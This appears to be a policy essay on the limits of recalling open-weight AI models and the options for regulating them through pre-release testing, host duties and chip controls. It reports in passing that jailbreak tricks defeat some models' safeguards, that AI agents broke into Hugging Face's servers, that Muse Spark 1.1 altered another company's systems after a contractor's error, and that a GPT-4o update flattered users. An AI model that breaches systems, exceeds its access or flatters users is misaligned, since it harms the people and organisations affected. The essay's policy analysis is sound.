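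No one can prove that a recall of published weights was complete, although a single working upload would prove that it wasn't. A government can honestly certify that it has wiped a model from the systems it controls. If a treaty required it to certify that no copies remained in its territory, its officials would have to sign a statement they had no way to check.

### When the developer still has the only copies

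By contrast, Anthropic was able to withdraw two closed models in June 2026. On 12 June, it received a US government order to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, and adds that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one.

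The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass method it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It therefore objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but complied.

The government then restored access in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them, and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

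Every step that fails for published weights was simple here. The government named two products, and one company, Anthropic, controlled access to them. Anthropic could switch them off without visiting customers, and any customer could check that they had stopped working. This was a suspension and not a recall in the strict sense, because Anthropic kept the weights. Customers also kept whatever the models had already written for them. For a regulator, suspension may well be better than deletion because a mistaken order can be reversed, and this order was mistaken if Anthropic was right about the evidence.

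Suspending a model works only while its weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A government could order a company to switch off a model without knowing that someone else already had a copy.

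Using this power may also push customers toward models that nobody can withdraw. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and promoted it as free of national restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the American action. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so only the timing and marketing of the release could have been a response.

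Their broader argument, that customers who see a model vanish will look for one they can keep, is more persuasive. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth must have come before the order, because they were writing less than three weeks after it. The order probably added to the existing demand for open weights, but nobody has measured by how much.

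### What removal from hosts achieves

Taking a model off the main hosts is still worthwhile in some cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions, but a motivated person can still get a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A teenager who wants to try something harmful may give up after a few dead links, but a criminal group or an intelligence service won't, and may have saved the model on the day of its release.

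Convenience seems to have a large effect on use. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. The instructions for 43 per cent of them mentioned Ollama, which lets users download and start a model with one command, and 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models accounted for 30 per cent of the applications, which the researchers attribute mainly to its default availability on Ollama.

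The timing supports the same conclusion. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when Ollama was maturing, and several months before the number of altered models on Hugging Face jumped. Other things changed over the same period, including the quality of the models, so this doesn't prove that easier access caused the growth. But it does suggest that fewer people would build on a model if the most convenient services dropped it, even though anyone determined could still find the weights.

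The other benefit is delay, because people have to find a working copy and make sure it isn't malware posing as the model. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, even a few days may allow companies to repair some of them. The delay is longest if hosts remove the file before others have copied it, which for WizardLM-2 would have meant acting within hours.

Authorities could measure both effects by asking people with ordinary computer skills to look for a withdrawn model, then recording how many found a working copy and how long it took. If most still found one within minutes, the removal would have achieved very little, however many copies the hosts had deleted.

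## How long a released model stays useful

Running a model does not use up its weights, whereas a bank of CFCs shrinks as the gas escapes. In ten years, Kimi K3 will still be able to do whatever it can do today, provided someone has the hardware and software to run it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users benefit from this because open weights give them a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw.

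A released model keeps its abilities, but they give less of an advantage as the technology around it improves. For example, a model that finds flaws in a web browser is less help to an attacker once the browser's makers have used a better model to find and fix the same flaws.

Some harms depend mostly on how capable a model is compared with other models, and others on how capable it is in absolute terms. An attacker facing a well-defended network needs tools roughly as good as the defender's. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison only needs a model good enough to provide them, and its answers don't get worse when better models appear.

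### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in months. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with a closed OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time was well ahead of both, scoring 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. A lag in months therefore shows how long ago closed models reached the same level, but it is a poor measure of how far ahead the best one is now.

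Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

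Comparisons between individual models are less precise. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put it at least eight months behind, while one at the top would put it roughly level with the best closed models of the same month. Averaging over several models reduces the error, and some of the error probably affects open and closed models alike.

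The points don't convert into months at a fixed rate either. Epoch compares its 8-point gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That is about twice the four-month lag, presumably because closed models' scores rise in jumps.

For cyberattacks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

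AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none has active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its own tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

That looks like the gap is closing, but later results are less clear. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat them. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October, Epoch AI's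 *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Epoch and AISI use different scales, so this doesn't prove the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign of steady narrowing.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they were 4.4 months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. It based the estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka scores models on one fixed version of an index, so that changes in the tests don't distort the comparison. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the major open models in his tracker were mostly two to six months behind on the day of release.

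| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyberattacks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability, at release | about 2–6 months |

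Several of these estimates may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be closer to eight. However, private tests could overstate the gap, because the outside companies that often host the open models for these tests may run them badly. A drafter who plans for a lag of four to eight months will probably be about right for general ability, but that range is less reliable for any single skill.

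### The stock that a later agreement would find

Suppose an agreement sets its cut-off date at 1 January 2028, and open models are then four to seven months behind closed ones. The stock of already released models will include some as capable as the best closed models of June to September 2027. If the negotiations take another year, that capability level moves forward a year as well.

A model published in the last month of negotiations may be more capable than any open model available when the talks began. Negotiators who have today's open models in mind are therefore likely to underestimate what they will have to exempt. Delay also enlarged the CFC bank, but a tonne of CFC-12 made in 1995 did no more damage than a tonne made in 1985.

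The lag stays at a few months only because developers keep publishing new models. In Raschka's tracker, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, was 64 days behind the matching closed model when it came out. By 3 December 2026 no better open model had replaced it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If an agreement stopped new open releases on 1 January 2028 and closed models kept improving, a year later the best model in the existing stock would be 16 to 19 months behind, unless people found ways to improve it.

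### What people can add after release

Further training is the most direct way to improve a released model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. The new model is the same size but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams. Most holders of the weights lack Moonshot's experts and computing power, so this gain is closer to what a well-funded company can achieve than to what a hobbyist can. Chinese developers are also fine-tuning their open models specifically for cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

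How much others can add to a released model depends partly on what its developer left out of the training data. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment in which researchers removed harmful material from a model's training data. This was more than ten times as effective at resisting later harmful training as safeguards added afterward. The method is promising for new models, but nobody can apply it to weights that others have already downloaded.

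Better tools can raise a model's performance without changing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 43.5 per cent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 56 per cent with them. On two programming tests, replacing one coding assistant with another changed the score by less than a point. The large gain came from having tools, so a model released with poor ones has the most room to improve. A search tool also lets an old model look up events that happened after its training.

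Mozilla's engineers had a similar experience when they used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the results to more capable models and much better techniques for steering and combining them. The newsletter Interconnects argues that standard comparisons of open and closed models leave out the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Those comparisons may miss part of what someone who has the weights can do with them.

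Cheaper computing also helps keep a released model useful, because many models give better answers if they spend longer on a question. In *JFinBench*, every model with adjustable effort scored higher and cost more to run at higher settings. As computing gets cheaper, people can afford to run the same released model at higher effort.

Epoch's list also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Consumers get those abilities from a newer, smaller model, while the older large model remains as hard to store as it was. After a cut-off date, this route would depend on whether developers could still publish small models.

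### The hardware needed to run one

Moonshot gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights and stores them in a format that uses 4 bits for each. The memory they need is:

*2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes*

Data centres run such models on accelerators, processors designed for this kind of arithmetic. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill 17.5 of them, so the operator needs at least 18. The published files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), which raises the minimum to 20. The difference comes partly from scaling numbers that the format stores alongside the weights.

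An operator also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and more machines to serve many users at once. Mozilla describes a setup with 64 or more accelerators. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights, less than 4 per cent, for each fragment of text, but it uses different weights for different fragments, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

By comparison, Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists an 8-bit version that takes up about 31 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes.

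| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 2.8 trillion | 27 billion |
| Memory at 4 bits each | 1,400 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 80 GB accelerators for the weights | at least 18 | 1, mostly empty |
| Fits on an ordinary laptop | no | yes |

People without a data centre therefore face a longer lag than the usual estimates suggest. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below it.

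This barrier is real but not very high. In July 2025 a developer ran an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights on two high-end desktop Macs (Willison, 2025). Three or four of the same machines should have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, though it might run slowly. Most people don't own computers that can run models this large and would rent access instead, which they can do for as long as some host is willing to run the model. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, processing 100 million fragments of text, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

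### Whether defenders of software catch up

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter defending open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argued that open models let more people find and repair flaws.

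When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models from Anthropic, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face then used open models instead, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The case shows that a defender may need a model whose safeguards it controls. It gives less support for releasing such models to everyone, since a developer can also give trusted defenders special access to a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register to use their strongest models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a company that discovers a break-in may not have time to register.

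The wider claim that defences catch up with a released model has a sound basis in software. Once a user installs an update that fixes a flaw, attackers can't exploit that flaw on the user's machine, whichever model they have. Defenders with the best closed models can also start early. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Epoch AI (2026) found that major organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. These figures don't measure how many flaws remain or how many users have installed the fixes.

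AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. For a given flaw, the preparation succeeds if:

*time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < lag*

Suppose a company takes a month to find a flaw and two weeks to fix it, and its customers take up to three months to install the update, for a total of four and a half months. If the lag is seven months, all customers will have installed the update before an open model can find the flaw, but if it is four months, the slowest customers will be exposed for two weeks.

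Even this is too optimistic, because attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview produced working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also turned 21 fixes for the core of Windows into 8 attacks that gave full control of the machine. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox fixes into attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them.

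Attackers have also noticed open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The dispute is largely about how fast people install security fixes. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument fits browsers and phones that update themselves, so old models will lose much of their value for attacking them. Papadatos's fits hospital equipment that may run the same software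 for years, and old models will keep most of their value there. Attackers can also use old models to find flaws in software written later, unless its makers first check it with something at least as good.

### Whether defences against disease catch up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the companies' letter within days in a post on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights have real benefits, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take several years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

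The second half of this argument is stronger. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines almost as easily as people copy model weights. A vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials, manufactured and then given to each person. A lead of four to seven months may be enough to repair a browser, but it won't be enough to develop and deliver a vaccine. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials and manufacturing would still take time.

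It is harder to judge how much a model would help an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models beat experts with doctorates by up to 60 per cent on some open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and were increasingly able to help with laboratory work in real time. But answering questions is different from growing a virus. The security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 to offer a detailed plan for an attack with engineered pathogens, but that isn't evidence that the plan would work. Amodei himself presents the danger as a worry to test before release, and the letter's opposite assumption needs testing just as much.

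Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures would help against misuse of any model, old or new, but they take years to put in place, so a country has to start before the danger is obvious.

For biology, a drafter should pay more attention to what a released model can do than to how far it trails the best one. AISI suggests that developers can make a harmful open model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer version. That may persuade people who want the best available model to switch, but someone planning an attack has no reason to switch if the old one is good enough.

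## Controlling new releases, hosting and computing power

A developer normally controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights, so a rule about publication can stop them from spreading. Copies persist after publication, but many people rely on a host to store or run the model, and the largest models need expensive chips that few people own. An agreement can therefore still place duties on developers, hosts and owners of large data centres. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

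### Testing before publication

Under a testing rule, a developer would notify an authority before publishing any model above a set threshold and give testers access to it. The testers would measure what the model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. The authority would then approve, delay or refuse publication.

The United States has part of such a system, but only for closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies how this would work. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, and the government might review open-weight models later if they became much more capable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*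 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models would be exempt. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check exactly which models it covers.

This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because mistakes are easier to correct in closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

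MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the next version of Meta's Muse Spark should not skip a test just because Meta plans to publish its weights. During a security test of the closed Muse Spark 1.1, a contractor's error gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems.

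Anthropic also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, exempting weaker ones such as those from universities and start-ups. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says tests should settle whether open models pose an extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from a rule that slows open competitors. But the rule would apply to its own models too, and its commercial interest doesn't affect whether the argument for testing is sound.

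Testers have to examine an open model differently from a closed one, because its users can switch off any filter around it and retrain the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that in a 2025 American government evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That result is good evidence about the models' safeguards, but it doesn't show how dangerous either group would be without them.

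Casper and colleagues call for tampering evaluations, in which testers modify the model as an attacker might and then measure what it can do. Testers should also give the model good tools, since users will. Passing would mean that the testers could not make the model dangerous with a stated amount of money, skill and computing power. A well-funded attacker might still succeed, so an authority should require testers to use more of these resources than it fears an attacker would.

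Checking compliance is fairly easy once the weights are public. Anyone can compare the hash of the published file with the hash of the tested file, and another government can repeat the tests on its own computers. For a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the access the developer gives them.

A developer that publishes model weights without approval reveals the breach by publishing, whereas a government can hide undeclared chemical shells for years. But if testers miss a dangerous ability, it may remain unknown until a researcher or an attacker demonstrates it. In both cases, the discovery comes after the weights have spread. Penalties may deter the next developer, but the agreement has to require approval before publication, because reporting a release afterward can't undo it.

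### Choosing which models to test

No authority could test every model on a site that hosts hundreds of thousands, so regulators need an easy way to identify the few that matter. China's draft export controls, published in October 2026, illustrate several options. The draft covers models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, have at least two trillion weights, or rank among the world's top ten, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

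| Threshold | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | before training starts | misses models trained efficiently |
| Number of weights | before training starts | misses small but capable models |
| World ranking | after testing | shifts whenever other models improve |
| Score on a test of dangerous skills | after testing | depends on how hard the testers try |

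A common rule of thumb for the amount of computing is:

*operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each fragment of text × fragments of training text*

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to process each fragment of text. By this rule, its developer would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training it on about 160 trillion fragments, so a model of this design can be well over the size limit and still fall under the computing limit. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, is far below the size limit and would need more than 600 trillion fragments to reach the computing limit.

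A company can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. This takes much less computing power than training a model with the same skills from scratch. Thresholds based on model size and computing power will miss some capable small models, and will likely miss more as training methods improve.

A rule that covers only the ten highest-ranked models would ignore next year's eleventh-best model, even though it may be more capable than today's best. That might be acceptable for cyberattacks, where defenders also improve, but it makes little sense for biology, where an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. A sensible rule would use computing power or model size to decide which large models to test, add spot checks on small models that do unusually well, and base the decision to publish on fixed test scores.

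It is unclear how many models the Chinese thresholds would cover. Shivam lists training on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, as a separate reason for control. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes it as a condition that a model must meet in addition to the size or ranking threshold. If both are required, a developer might avoid the controls by training a very large model on other data.

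### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer can try to make a model safe enough to publish by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or by training it to resist later changes. AISI's experiment with filtered training data, described above, was encouraging, but the wider evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove whole areas of science or engineering. In several experiments, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, and the effect held up fairly well under later training. Filtering was much less effective at controlling general behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, or at removing narrow scientific topics. One study found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, so results evidently depend on the details of the method.

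Filtering adds little to the computing needed to train a model. In one experiment it added less than one per cent, although the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Hacking is a harder case because people use much of the same knowledge to attack and defend software, so a model trained without any information about software flaws couldn't help anyone repair them.

Casper and colleagues write that someone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this slow and expensive. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for harmless purposes.

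An agreement should therefore assume that any safeguard can be overcome at some cost, and require testers to report what that cost was. The cost will fall as computing gets cheaper. Still, filtering seems to work best in biology, where defenders need the most time, so it is worth requiring there even if it does little against cyberattacks.

### Releasing in stages

An agreement could also require staged release, with a minimum time for each stage. A developer would first open the model to selected testers, then offer it as an online service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened.

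The delay would help defenders. If an open model matches the best closed models of four months earlier, and its developer offers it only as a service for another three months, defenders have seven months before attackers can download a model that capable. Customers and researchers using the service will report some flaws, so defenders don't have to find them all themselves.

The service stage can't replace tampering tests, because customers don't have the weights and their use can't show what people will do after removing the safeguards. An authority can easily check the release dates, but if an employee or a thief copies the weights during the delay, it may not find out until someone uploads them.

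The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, wants to make staged releases routine. Developers of closed models have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes that in return they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. It wants American models to compete with Chinese ones, which accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones.

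An advantage of this proposal is that developers get something in exchange for being tested. The institute admits that few models would be suitable, since each has to be good enough to attract users, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals who want to copy the developer's best work. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators. A company that could lose its antitrust protection by missing a March release would have strong reasons to dispute a bad result in February. The plan can work only if a failed test postpones the release and the company keeps its protection.

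### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

If somebody publishes a model that failed its test, an authority can put it on a list. Hosts would then have to delete it, block new uploads of the same file and stop running it for customers. The list would need to include known derivatives, and hosts would need a way to report new ones, because the original file's hash does not match an altered copy.

MacCarthy supports a ban of this kind for models that fail their safety assessments. He replies to the technology reporter Tony Peng, who argued that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that only outlaws will have guns if governments outlaw guns. He says that governments ban many things that some people still obtain, and that people who want a banned model would need either a platform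 such as Hugging Face or rented servers, both of which the law can regulate.

MacCarthy is right that a ban can be useful without being complete, but he overstates how much hosts control. People already share weights as torrents and on private disks, and a small model can run without a rented server. Images of child sexual abuse, which he also mentions, are a closer comparison than guns because they too are files that people can copy. Governments pursue both the hosts and the people who keep such images, which makes the images harder to find but does not eliminate them. The same result would be valuable for a model that helps with common fraud, but far less reassuring for one that could help a single group start a pandemic.

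Amodei makes a related objection to proposals to ban American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argues that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. This is a good argument against controlling ordinary users, but a weaker one against imposing duties on hosts, which may serve attackers as well as businesses.

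Cloud providers need different duties from model hosts. A host offers a model as a service, so it knows which model it is running. A cloud provider rents out machines and usually knows who the customer is and how many chips they use, but it may not know which software they have installed. To find out, it would have to look into the customer's work, which hospitals and banks would have good reason to refuse. An agreement can reasonably require cloud providers to check the identity of large customers and to act on evidence of a listed model, but not to recognise every model on every rented machine.

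Inspectors could check hosts by searching for listed models under different names and by asking hosted models questions that reveal which model is answering. They could also watch services that publish usage figures, such as OpenRouter, where the three most used models in October 2026 were Chinese, according to the Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If a listed model appeared in these figures, somebody would be hosting it in breach of the rules. But if it later disappeared, inspectors could not tell from the figures whether users had given it up or started running it on private machines.

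The US government is considering making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese AI models they use. People who described the plan to Reuters said it aimed to discourage reliance on Chinese models without imposing new restrictions. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. An agreement could instead ask large companies to tell a regulator privately which open models they depend on, whatever country the models come from. The regulator would then know which companies to warn before it listed a model.

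### Chips and large customers

Computing power is the closest thing in AI to a declared stockpile. Advanced chips are physical objects, few companies make them, and running them in large numbers requires a building with a large electricity supply. Inspectors can count them, which they can't do with copies of a model's weights.

The most detailed control on large users so far is an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or certain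 other countries.

The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule works mainly by making suppliers ask how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who use intermediaries, and it counts the combined computing power of data centres that share work. It can even apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them to a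 restricted customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An AI agreement could use the same approach to cover existing equipment without anyone having to collect it.

A rough calculation shows what the limit does. Suppose each of the 750 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible speed in practice:

*750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second*

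*10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10½ years*

A customer at the American limit would therefore need a decade to train one model at China's draft computing threshold. The same 750 chips could run about 37 copies of Kimi K3, at 20 chips each. By the same rule of thumb, they could fine-tune Kimi K3 on 10 billion fragments of text in about six hours. The limit seriously hinders training a leading model from scratch, but hardly affects running or altering one that a developer has already published.

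Lowering the limit would catch more of these users, along with many ordinary businesses, but no check on data centres can catch someone running a small model on a laptop. Small models have tended to match the best models from a year or less before, so controls on large users may delay wide access to a given ability by only about a year, unless release rules also cover small models.

Chip controls also fail because of smuggling and false ownership, and the evidence tends to appear late. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that investigators recently found Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom. The best Nvidia chip that China may officially buy is the older H200. Those enforcing an agreement could detect diversion sooner by comparing manufacturers' sales with what data centres declare, and checking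 both against electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to report their chip imports and power use.

The American rule may also be legally weak. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company challenging the rule could argue that the department would not have needed the bill if it already had that authority. Governments that want lasting checks on computing should give their regulators explicit authority.

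Amodei supports chip controls because he believes China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips because they are trying to develop their own, which he thinks will take many years. If they succeed, American controls will be much less effective. An agreement requiring both countries to declare their large data centres would depend less on who makes the chips.

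### The case against restricting open releases

In July, a group of companies defended open weights in a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, while Anthropic declined, according to the Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Nvidia benefits when many companies run their own models, because they all need chips. The commercial interests on each side are about equally obvious, so they don't help much in deciding who is right.

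The letter's strongest point is that open models give customers control and keep prices down. Amodei agrees with much of this. Testing only the most capable models would preserve most of these benefits, since the great majority of open models would never reach the threshold for testing. The letter is more persuasive against a general ban, which Anthropic says it has never sought, than against testing.

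The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, questions whether restricting a model contains its capabilities. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026. Within weeks, according to the institute's *Model Panic*, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported results comparable to Mythos's on the same software by combining several older open-weight models. The institute concludes that restricting a model determines who can use it easily, but that the ability spreads by other routes.

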